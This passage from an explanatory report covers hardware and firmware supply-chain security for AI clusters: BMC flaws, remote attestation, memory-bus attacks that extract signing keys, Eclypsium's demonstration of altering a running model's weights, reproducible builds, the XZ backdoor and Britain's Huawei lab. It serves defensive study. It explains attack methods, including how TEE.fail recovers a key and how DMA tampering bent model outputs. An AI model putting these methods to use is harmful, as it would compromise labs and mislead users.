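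| Supermicro BMCs | A wide range of boards; no count | Not known | Not needed, though Supermicro kept the same key |
| ShadowHammer | 57,000 known, perhaps a million | About 7 months | Yes |
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | About 9 months | Yes, after signing its products again |

The thefts at Nvidia and MSI came to light quickly because the thieves wanted money and published what they had. A state service that stole a firmware key would have good reason to keep the theft secret and use the key on only a few targets. The table therefore probably makes stolen keys look easier to discover than they are.

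### Management controllers in AI clusters

A flaw in a BMC's signature check is more useful to an attacker than the same flaw in most other components, because the BMC controls much of the server and its firmware survives a disk wipe. In a training cluster, one management network usually connects thousands of BMCs. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised BMC can give access to "an entire fleet of devices." NVIDIA researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-center BMC firmware and wrote working exploits for nine.

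Attackers have already used BMC flaws. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a BMC firmware that many server makers use, to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. It lets an attacker on the network skip the login and has the maximum severity score of 10. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* reports that AMI has released updates. The listing doesn't identify the attackers or victims.

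Moore's *Lights Out* (2026), presented at the Black Hat conference in August, is the most extensive recent survey. His company, runZero, sells software for finding devices on networks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. His team reported 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical, across 31 vendors. Most require a valid login to exploit, but four attack chains on three vendors' software don't. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists products from Supermicro, Dell, HPE and AMI among those affected and withholds the details while vendors prepare fixes.

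Moore found that an attacker without a password could take over 22.9% of the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) his team saw on the public internet, compared with 2.0% using only previously known flaws. About a fifth of those devices were decoys that researchers had set up to attract hackers. His team counted the decoys but didn't test them, so the share among real devices is nearer 29%. Inside corporate networks he found 29.2%, which is the better guide for an AI lab, since a competent lab doesn't put its BMCs on the internet. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for AI clusters.

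Moore found several flaws in how vendors check firmware. One vendor protected its BMC images only with a checksum, which detects accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone can recalculate it after altering a file. Another vendor's BMC read the public key from a file that an attacker could replace. A third had a bug in the verification code, so a malicious file could exploit the code meant to check it. But Moore also reported that altering the firmware was hard even for his team, and that getting from the BMC into the main server was harder still.

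His team did much of the work with language models, which processed 38 billion tokens in a month. Most of the leads were wrong, and people had to sort them. But a state service could run the same search on any firmware it can download.

Moore's work also covers AI hardware. His team tried to get from a login to the host on platforms including Nvidia's BlueField-3, a data processing unit that is well placed to read or redirect the data that accelerators exchange. Moore also reported flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system that Nvidia, Supermicro, Dell and the hyperscalers build on. Because they share this code, they all benefit from a good audit and are all affected by any flaw it misses.

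### What to ask a vendor

| Question for the vendor | Good evidence | Could the lab check alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the private key, and who can use it? | A hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key, and a rule that two people approve each use | No, though it can search its firmware for known leaked and test keys |
| What has the key signed? | A log of every signature, which the vendor regularly compares with its list of releases | No, though it can ask whether the firmware on its servers is in the log |
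| Can you cancel a key? | A demonstration on a sample device, which then rejects a file signed with the canceled key | Only if the vendor supplies such a file |
| Will the device accept old firmware? | A rejected attempt to install a genuine older version | Yes, on a spare machine |

A signing log would help most against a thief who can use the vendor's signing system but can't alter the log. It might have exposed ShadowHammer, because the altered updater would have appeared in the log without a matching release. It would not have exposed SolarWinds, where the backdoor was in an official release, and it can't record what someone signs elsewhere with a stolen copy of the key. Revocation also depends on more than the vendor. Matrosov and Pagani found that one of the two official lists of forbidden start-up programs lacked entries that were on Microsoft's list. Machines that used that list were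 left open to a known attack for more than six months.

The rollback test is informative and takes little effort. Ivanov ran it on a Supermicro board in 2025, and the board accepted an older version of its BMC firmware. A lab can also change one bit in a genuine update and confirm that the device rejects it. Every vendor's product should pass that test, but the flawed Supermicro BMCs would have passed too, because their flaw appeared only when someone also rewrote the table. Finding that kind of flaw takes a specialist weeks of work on one product.

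A compromised device can report a false firmware version, so its own report proves little. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in 2021 on HPE's baseboard management controllers (BMCs), faked firmware upgrades while staying in place. A lab can instead read the BMC's memory chip with outside equipment and compare the contents with the vendor's file. This takes a technician's time for every server, so it suits checks on a sample of servers or a suspicious machine.

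Most operators will still depend on other people's discoveries. Chamorro and Weekly recount in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that Cloudflare, which runs a large global network, learned of critical flaws in its BMC software from a trusted vendor. An outside tester can do a good deal without a vendor's permission, since many vendors publish their firmware. Moore's team collected 282 versions from 40 vendors and could fully unpack 168 with standard tools. For the rest, a tester would need much more time or the vendor's help.

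## Roots of trust and remote attestation

Remote attestation makes it much harder for a compromised device to misreport its firmware, as devices with the iLOBleed implant did. As the device starts, a small protected component called the root of trust records what the device is about to run, signs the record with a key that the rest of the device can't read, and sends it to another machine for checking. The lab can then check the device without opening the server or trusting its operating system, though it still has to trust the protected component and the company that made it.

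### How a device reports what it started

The details differ between vendors, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, often by burning it into tiny fuses, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip of that model.
2. When the chip powers on, permanent code calculates the hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece hashes the next one before running it, and so on.
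3. The chip adds each hash, called a measurement, to a register that software can add to but can't reset: new value = H(old value ‖ measurement), where ‖ means joining two values end to end.
4. The verifier, a machine that the lab trusts, sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with its key.
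6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the register's value with the one that the vendor's genuine firmware should produce.

Suppose someone has altered the second of four pieces of firmware. The first piece adds the altered code's hash to the register before that code runs. The altered code can then report false hashes for the third and fourth pieces, but it can't return the register to the expected value without breaking the hash function. This is a good defense against implants like the NSA's IRONCHEF, which altered the BIOS, provided that the server measures the BIOS.

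Code signing lets a device decide whether to accept a file, while attestation lets a verifier decide whether to trust the device. The verifier can therefore reject a device running an old version of its code with a known flaw, even though the vendor's signature on that version is valid. It can also withhold something the device needs. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, announced in October 2026 that its customers' systems could demand valid attestation before releasing secrets or decrypting data. A lab could use this to keep its weights encrypted until a server has passed attestation.

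### Confidential computing

Attestation is half of confidential computing, a technology that lets a customer run work on a machine without trusting its operator. The processor sets aside a protected area, the trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never gets. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, and Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects parts of individual programs.

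Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the setup with an Intel host. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and encryption covers its link to the host and NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The verifier receives separate reports on the virtual machine and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

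Nvidia's older H100 and H200 systems offer less protection. According to Nvidia, their eight-GPU mode covers the four switches connecting the GPUs and measures the switches' configuration, but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. An implant on those links could read the traffic.

Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that encryption can't cover the arithmetic itself. Confidential computing can therefore protect weights from a compromised host but not from a Trojan in the accelerator.

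### What the verifier takes on trust

A passing attestation report is good evidence only if the key is still secret, the measuring code reports accurately, the expected values are correct, and the vendor that certified the key is trustworthy. A supply-chain attacker could target any of these.

Anyone who copies a chip's attestation key can sign any report, on any computer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive these keys. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts firmware, then read the seed through weak access controls on the fuse hardware. Each firmware version has a different key so that a verifier can tell a patched processor from an unpatched one. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for any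 version, so an unpatched processor can pass as a patched one.

Stealing a key suits an interceptor because he can do it without leaving a trace. He could copy the key, return the server to its box unaltered, and forge attestation reports months later. He would still need a way to get altered firmware onto the machine or to put another machine in its place.

Measurements are only as reliable as the hardware that runs the measuring code. They are hashes of files, so they don't change if someone puts a Trojan in the processor's circuitry or alters an unmeasured part on the board. The NSA's FLUXBABBITT device, for example, might not have changed any measurement. Power supplies, cables and sockets usually have no key for signing a report.

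More devices can now attest to the firmware they run. Nvidia's BlueField data processing units, for example, can sign a report on their own firmware, according to the blog post *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026). A lab can ask its server maker for a list of every device in the machine that runs firmware and whether each one attests, since a sensible attacker would put an implant in a device that doesn't.

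The expected values normally come from the vendor. If an attacker alters the firmware while the vendor is building it, as happened to SolarWinds's software, the vendor will publish the hash of the altered version. The verifier will then accept the altered firmware and flag a clean copy. A lab without the vendor's values might record its own from the first servers it receives, but this is no better if those servers already contain the implant. As with chips, comparing values across shipments would at least expose tampering that affected only some shipments.

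Trust in the certificate also depends on the vendor. Anyone who stole the vendor's certification key, or a government that could compel the vendor to use it, could certify a fake chip, just as someone with a stolen code-signing key can approve altered firmware. A lab can limit the damage by recording the public key of each chip it receives and rejecting all others. This stops an outsider's machine from joining the cluster later, but it doesn't exclude a fake that came with the original delivery.

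### Reading keys off the memory bus

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Memory traffic passes through the interposer, so an attacker can observe or interfere with it.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
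| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Technology attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory traffic | Only watches | Only watches |
| Access needed | Physical, to the motherboard | Physical, to the server | Physical, plus control of the operating system's kernel |

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities developed Battering RAM. Intel and AMD had already responded to the group's earlier attack, BadRAM, with software fixes that look for misdirected memory. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally when the server starts and redirects traffic only after the attacker flips a switch. The attacker can then corrupt protected data or replace it with an old copy, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven described the access needed as "limited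 physical access to a server's motherboard."

WireTap and TEE.fail are attacks developed mostly by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue. *TEE.fail*, a poster on the second attack (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), explains that both rely on a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. An observer can't decrypt the data but can recognize it when it appears again.

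This is enough to steal a signing key. To sign something, a processor picks a one-time secret number *k*, and the signing software fills a table with precomputed values. It then looks up entries in the table, choosing each one according to the next few bits of *k*. The researchers noted how each entry looked in encrypted form as the software wrote it. When the software read an entry back, they recognized it and so learned those bits. The standard signature equation then gives the private key:

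*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the signed message, *r* and *s* make up the signature, and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who has seen the signature and the message knows everything on the right-hand side except *k*, and the attack needed only one signature to recover *d*.

Chuang and colleagues attacked fully updated Intel machines that Intel's attestation service rated as trustworthy. With a key from one of these machines, they could sign reports for computers that had no protection. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and so ran GPU workloads outside any TEE while the checks passed. They did not have to break the GPU, because the software they tested relied on the Intel report as evidence that the rest of the machine was trustworthy.

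Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacks are also quick. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts WireTap at under 45 minutes, and an account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The three minutes presumably leave out preparation, but either time would fit within an ordinary shipping delay.

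Intel responded that physical attacks of this kind are outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to withstand. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the DDR5 result did not change this position. AMD takes the same view, according to Chuang and colleagues, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption on existing processors.

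The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company's guards. But confidential computing offers little protection against interdiction, because interceptors, like repair technicians, have exactly the access that the vendors exclude. A lab that cites it as protection against tampered hardware is relying on it for something its makers say it was not designed to do.

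TEE.fail uses a logic analyzer, a bench instrument that nobody could hide in a delivered server, so the attack is better for stealing a key in transit than for spying on a cluster after delivery. Battering RAM's interposer is closer to an implant, but it works only on DDR4, and a photograph of the memory slots might reveal it. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestation only from particular processors in places known to be secure. A lab that owns its machines can do this easily, but it wouldn't help if someone had copied a key from one of the lab's own processors before delivery.

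### Eclypsium's demonstration

An attacker can also change a machine's memory after it has started, without compromising the attestation keys. On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium, a security company in Portland, Oregon, published a demonstration of this on an Nvidia platform. Garland (2026) said in Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, that Nvidia had partnered with the company on the work.

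The researchers altered the weights of a model while it was running. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, an attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach a data processing unit (DPU) or a baseboard management controller (BMC), and certain security settings must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can use direct memory access, a feature that lets a device read and write a server's memory without involving the main processor. The attack takes less than a minute, and the researchers said the model's user would notice nothing.

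In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay home rather than go to the hospital. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could also bias a model toward "selecting an unsafe dependency" (outside code with a security hole). For a lab that lets its models write its software, that would be worse than a bad answer to one user.

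Nvidia's spokesperson said the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware specialist Bloomberg had quoted in 2018, reviewed the findings for CNN and saw no reason to doubt them. He said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. Nvidia and FitzPatrick are probably both right, since a well-known technique can still work on a badly configured machine.

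Eclypsium sells a platform for verifying the hardware in AI data centers, and in December 2025 it joined Inception, Nvidia's program for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). Nvidia had announced its own security platform a month before the demonstration. Both companies benefit if customers worry about this kind of attack and buy protection. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the practical risk depends on how many real clusters run with the relevant settings off, which a staged demonstration can't establish. Moore's survey of BMCs suggests that the first step, getting control of a management device, is possible in many corporate networks.

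Start-up measurements would have looked normal throughout an attack like this, because the firmware never changed. Attestation could still help beforehand if the signed report covers the memory protection settings, because the verifier can then refuse to send weights to a machine that has them switched off.

### What the draft SL5 standard demands of accelerators

The draft SL5 standard assumes that an attacker may already control the host. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the accelerator to protect itself, without relying on the host for anything important. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation they use as their example, meets some of their demands:

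| What the draft demands | What it is meant to stop | Nvidia's Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| A key from manufacture, in storage the host can't reach, and signed start-up measurements | Altered firmware or a substituted accelerator | Signs attestation reports |
| The accelerator decides which of its memory the host can read | A compromised host | Depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Signature checks on all code, including the small programs that do the arithmetic | Unauthorized code | Depends on the CPU's TEE |
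| Encrypted links between accelerators | Taps on cables and switches | Available in confidential mode |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Physical attack | Outside the vendor's threat model |
| A block on combining approved operations to leak data | A compromised host | Missing from current products |

The GPU's dependence on the CPU is a serious shortcoming. TEE.fail shows that an attacker who broke the Intel processor's protection could get around Nvidia's without touching the GPU. An accelerator that controlled its own memory would also be a much harder target for an attack like Eclypsium's.

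The last row of the table concerns what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which a compromised host could run only operations that the lab has approved, but in an order that copies the weights out. The draft mentions two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the CPU from the trusted components and has the accelerator's firmware check the order of tasks. The other is to allow only large, prebuilt programs that somebody has verified as a whole. A lab can do that without the vendor's help, but it complicates the lab's own engineering.

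Some of the draft's measures are too weak for its threat model. It describes keys burned in at manufacture as an accelerator's "unforgeable identity," but the Milan attack, published two months later, recovered such a secret from a processor using only software. Under the draft, accelerators would also accept any firmware signed by the manufacturer, which would not stop an attack like the one on SolarWinds. The draft does include continuous checking of attestation and logs that reveal any tampering, so a lab could at least find out later which machines had run a bad version.

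Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time. CoreWeave plans to offer Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, in the last quarter of 2026, and to extend Nvidia's third version of confidential computing across its CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. This wider coverage doesn't by itself make the accelerator independent of the CPU or resistant to physical attack. The draft warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to raise them while the vendor is still planning the chip. If a lab wants to protect a cluster at SL5 in 2028, much of the planning for its chips has presumably already happened.

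## Tying vendor software to its source code

Remote attestation can show that a device runs the firmware its vendor released, but not that this firmware is free of backdoors. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the device runs. An attacker who tampers with this step, as in the SolarWinds case, can add a backdoor to the binary without changing the source code that people review.

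Vendors can offer a list of the software's components or a signed record of how they built it, and some let outsiders repeat the build. These measures guard against different attacks, though people often discuss them as if they were one thing.

### Component lists, build records and rebuilds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, usually with each one's version, supplier and hash. It helps companies find affected systems when a common component has a flaw. In December 2021 a severe flaw turned up in Log4j, a small logging tool inside thousands of products, and many companies spent weeks working out which of their systems contained it. With good SBOMs they could have searched for it. But an SBOM is only the maker's claim, and someone who secretly adds code won't list it.

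Build provenance is a signed record of how, where and from what source somebody built a program. The best-known scheme for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021 and an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation, now maintains. SLSA has four levels for builds:

| Level | What the maker does | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
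| L1 | Publishes a record of the build, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| L2 | Builds on a hosted service, which signs the record | Someone who alters the program after the build |
| L3 | Uses a service that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Someone with a developer's account who tries to forge the record |

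Even at L3, the buyer still has to trust the build service. The SolarWinds attackers controlled the machines that built the software, so a record signed by those machines could have named the correct source code and still been false.

A reproducible build gives the same program, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it from the same source. An outsider can therefore rebuild the program and compare hashes without trusting the maker's machines. This takes some work, because compilers tend to embed the time, folder names and other details of the machine in their output. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked on this since 2013, and more than 90% of its packages now rebuild identically in tests. A rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, but outsiders didn't have the source code. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing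 the results.

Having several organizations rebuild a program gives more assurance than having one do it. If an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each of three rebuilders, and those chances are independent, the chance that he controls all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The chances aren't independent if all three rebuilders use the same compromised compiler.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Compilers are usually written in the language they compile, so each version translates the source code of the next. Thompson's attack took advantage of this:

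1. He added code to the compiler's source that recognized Unix's login program and made it accept a password he knew.
2. He added more code that recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the result.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source.

Thompson's backdoor remained in the installed copy of the compiler even though the source code of the compiler and the login program was clean. Recompiling the compiler with that copy produced another bad compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Rebuilding the software and comparing hashes wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because everyone who used the bad compiler would get the same bad program.

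David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a reply in a 2005 paper and his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It needs a second compiler from a different origin. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s* and the second compiler *T*. If *A* is honest, compiling *s* with *A* gives *A* again. The tester then does this:

*X* = *T*(*s*), then *Y* = *X*(*s*), and compares *Y* with *A*

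*X* has different machine instructions from *A* because a different compiler produced it. But both come from the same source, so they should produce the same output. *Y* and *A* should therefore be identical, bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's additions, *Y* won't have them, and the two won't match.

*T* doesn't have to be a good compiler or even a trustworthy one, as long as it lacks the same hidden additions, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler a tester might choose. Wheeler ran the test on GCC, which compiles much of the world's Linux software. The test requires the compiler's source, and the compiler must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. A match proves only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source.

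### What would have caught the XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression programs on nearly every Linux machine. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its only maintainer, gained the right to publish releases, and put a backdoor into two versions released in February and March 2024. The backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands on a machine through SSH, the usual service for remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March because logins took about half a second longer than they should have. By then the bad versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora but few production servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though many people suspected a state because Jia Tan had been so patient.

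Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in the project's public repository, in files that looked like test data. It did nothing there because the script that unpacked it during a build was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributors download and compile.

| Evidence | Would it have caught the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| SBOM | No. It would have correctly listed the bad version of XZ, which would have helped people find it afterward |
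| Provenance for a distributor's package | No. The record would have truthfully named the official archive |
| Provenance for the release archive | Perhaps, if distributors had accepted only archives that a build service made from the public repository |
| Rebuilding the package from the archive | No. The rebuilt package would have contained the same backdoor |
| Rebuilding the archive from the repository | Yes, in principle, though such archives often contained extra generated files, so a difference wouldn't have stood out |
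| Wheeler's test | No. The compiler was honest |

An attacker in Jia Tan's position could also have put the script in the repository, which would have defeated the two checks that might have worked. That would have been riskier because other people read the repository, though few were reading this one. All of this evidence ties a program to its source, and here the attacker had authority over the source. Freund found the backdoor by noticing unusual behavior on a running machine.

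### The software in an AI cluster

An AI cluster runs both open and closed code, and the closed code is mostly in the lower layers, where an implant would be hardest to detect.

| Software | Is the source public? | SBOM or provenance | Could an outsider rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux operating system | Yes | Available from several distributors | Mostly |
| PyTorch, the library many labs use to write models | Yes | The main public index for Python packages has supported signed provenance since 2024 | Yes, though matching the official copy bit for bit takes work |
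| The part of Nvidia's driver inside the Linux kernel | Yes, since 2022 | Depends on who packages it | Yes |
| CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs | Mostly not | Nvidia provides SBOMs for some packaged software | No |
| GPU firmware | No | Apparently none public | No |
| BMC firmware based on OpenBMC | The shared base is, but vendors' additions often aren't | The build tools can generate an SBOM | Only if the server maker publishes everything it added |
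| AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware | No, though server makers can license it | Depends on the server maker | No |
| Network card firmware | Usually not | Apparently none public | No |

The lab doesn't need to match the vendor's copy of the open parts, because it can compile its own from source it has reviewed. It then has to trust only the source, the compiler and its own build machines. A lab that did this with XZ's release archive would still have ended up with the backdoor.

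The source code for the kernel part of Nvidia's driver shows less than it appears to, because much of the work of running the GPU happens in closed firmware that the driver loads onto it. AMD's accelerators also use a driver in the Linux kernel with closed firmware beneath it. Nvidia's assembler, which produces its GPUs' final machine instructions, is closed too, so outsiders could not carry out Wheeler's test on it. A Thompson-style attack on the assembler could add instructions to every model's compiled code without leaving a trace in anyone's source code.

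If a firmware build is reproducible, a lab could rebuild the firmware from source, calculate its hash and use attestation to admit only devices that report the same hash. The lab would then no longer have to trust the vendor's build machines. This could work today for a BMC with fully public code and a trustworthy way of measuring it. It can't work for a current Nvidia GPU unless Nvidia lets someone else see the firmware source and repeat the build.

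### US federal rules after January 2026

For a few years the US government pushed vendors toward supplying some of this evidence. After SolarWinds, a 2021 presidential order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure development. In memos of 2022 and 2023, the White House budget office then told agencies to collect attestations from their software vendors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). These attestations are signed promises that the company followed NIST's guidance, and are unrelated to the cryptographic reports that chips produce. The cybersecurity agency CISA wrote a standard form for them.

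On 23 January 2026 the budget office withdrew both memos. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and said they had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may keep using the attestation form, and they may add a contract clause entitling them to a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the clause should cover the software running in production. The memo also refers agencies to CISA's 2023 framework for hardware bills of materials, which list a product's physical parts, but it doesn't require these either. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the attestations into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

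Some of the companies filling in the forms disagreed about the burden. Lipner, executive director of the software security industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the requirement wasn't especially burdensome and that his group's main concern was that it covered only some of NIST's practices. SAFECode's members are presumably companies with mature security programs, so a small vendor might have found the requirement harder to meet.

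The change has a limited effect on AI labs because the rules bound only companies selling to the government, and a signed promise to follow good practice would not have stopped the intrusion at SolarWinds. A lab may lose a little bargaining power, since it can no longer count on its vendors having signed such a promise for their federal customers. SBOMs may become easier to get because the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to produce them from December 2027, though not to publish them.

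### Britain's Huawei laboratory

Neither set of rules gives an outsider access to the vendor's source code. Britain arranged such access with one vendor, the Chinese company Huawei, and the results are unusually well documented. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to manage the risk of using Huawei equipment in British telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its technical work. NCSC called HCSEC a fundamental component of its arrangements with Huawei.

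Huawei paid for the laboratory that inspected its products, which was an obvious weakness. In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether the laboratory could be independent of Huawei's headquarters. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the committee wanted GCHQ to employ the staff, or at least stronger oversight. The government chose oversight and set up a board in early 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei and the telephone companies. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ had the final say.

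The board relied on two annual checks. The NCSC judged whether the staff were technically competent, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with them. The government paid for the audit, and the auditors held the same security clearance as the laboratory's staff. They looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing and the reporting of results, but not at the quality of the testing or at who could get into the building or its computers.

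The auditors never found a serious problem, but they repeatedly found late deliveries. Huawei missed the agreed deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests in 2019, and for six of nine hardware requests in 2020. The auditors also found that three reports, all about minor issues, had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the telephone companies. The board accepted that none of this had damaged the work. It was more worried about a contractual dispute in 2020 that in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the laboratory examined.

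The laboratory was small, with 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. All of them needed the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold, which typically took six months to get. Many applicants dropped out at this stage, and three people hired in 2017 failed the vetting and had to leave. In 2018 the laboratory moved into a new building, which Huawei inspected and approved to hold all its source code.

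### The search for a match

The staff could read Huawei's source code, but they also had to know that the telephone companies' equipment ran programs built from it. The board called this match binary equivalence. If the staff could not check for it, Huawei could in theory have shown the laboratory clean code and shipped different code.

The laboratory first tried to match the software to its source code in 2011 but couldn't, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and build environments for all its products, and it delivered the code again during 2017. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) noted that every new package contained more code than before.

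Having the full source code wasn't enough to tie Huawei's software to it, because Huawei itself could not build the same program twice. The NCSC and the laboratory had Huawei analyze four products from different parts of the company, and all four had this problem. About seven years after the laboratory opened, and after a lot of work by everyone involved, they got one product to build repeatably from source to the released version, but no British company was using that version yet.

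| Year | Product evaluations completed | Progress on matching programs to source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product matched |
| 2018 | 39 | Four products supplied, but checks unfinished |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds matched |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Eight builds, "in line with expectations" |

The first match did not lead quickly to others. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that checking the four products had exposed wider flaws in how Huawei built its software. According to Converge Digest, the report described a build process with "no end-to-end integrity" and outdated tools, some of them non-deterministic. Huawei also kept changing the product for each customer, so in 2019 the laboratory had to analyze five versions of one 5G base station for Britain's four mobile networks.

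By the end of 2019 the laboratory had matched eight builds. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* still described this as "a bespoke project, rather than a consistent output of Huawei's build process," and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The 2021 report also gave a figure of eight but did not make clear whether these were additional builds. Huawei promised that from December 2020 every official release to British telephone companies would have a matching build.

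### "Limited assurance"

In 2018 the board told the National Security Adviser that it could provide "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was the missing link between source code and program. Another was that Huawei's products depended on another company's operating system, and would stay in use after its normal support ended in 2020. The NCSC discovered the operating system problem on a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017. Fixing it often meant sending someone to replace a circuit board. Huawei and the telephone companies had dealt with 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020.

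The board repeated the verdict in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 it was slightly more positive, reporting good progress on specific problems but "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering. The NCSC expected to be able to give better assurance if Parliament passed a new telecommunications security law.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects the laboratory found, which were ordinary programming errors, including fixed passwords, cryptographic mistakes and hundreds of other flaws a year. Huawei (2019) went further, saying that year's report confirmed that its technology had no backdoors. But the NCSC's view of the defects is weak evidence about code the laboratory never saw, or about programs it couldn't match to source code. A backdoor designed to look like a mistake would also have been hard to pick out among so many real ones.

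The laboratory gave the NCSC a detailed list of weaknesses, and in 2019 it found some serious enough that the telephone companies had to take emergency measures. After ten years it had neither found a backdoor nor ruled one out, so critics could call the arrangement a failure. The NCSC argued that finding weaknesses was a sign that the model was working, which seems fair as long as nobody expected the laboratory to certify the equipment as clean.

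### What happened to the laboratory

American sanctions did more to end Huawei's role in British 5G than anything the laboratory reported. The US government restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019 and soon added Huawei's British company to the list of restricted firms. This also covered the laboratory, which was part of that company and had trouble buying testing tools. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the laboratory into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list.

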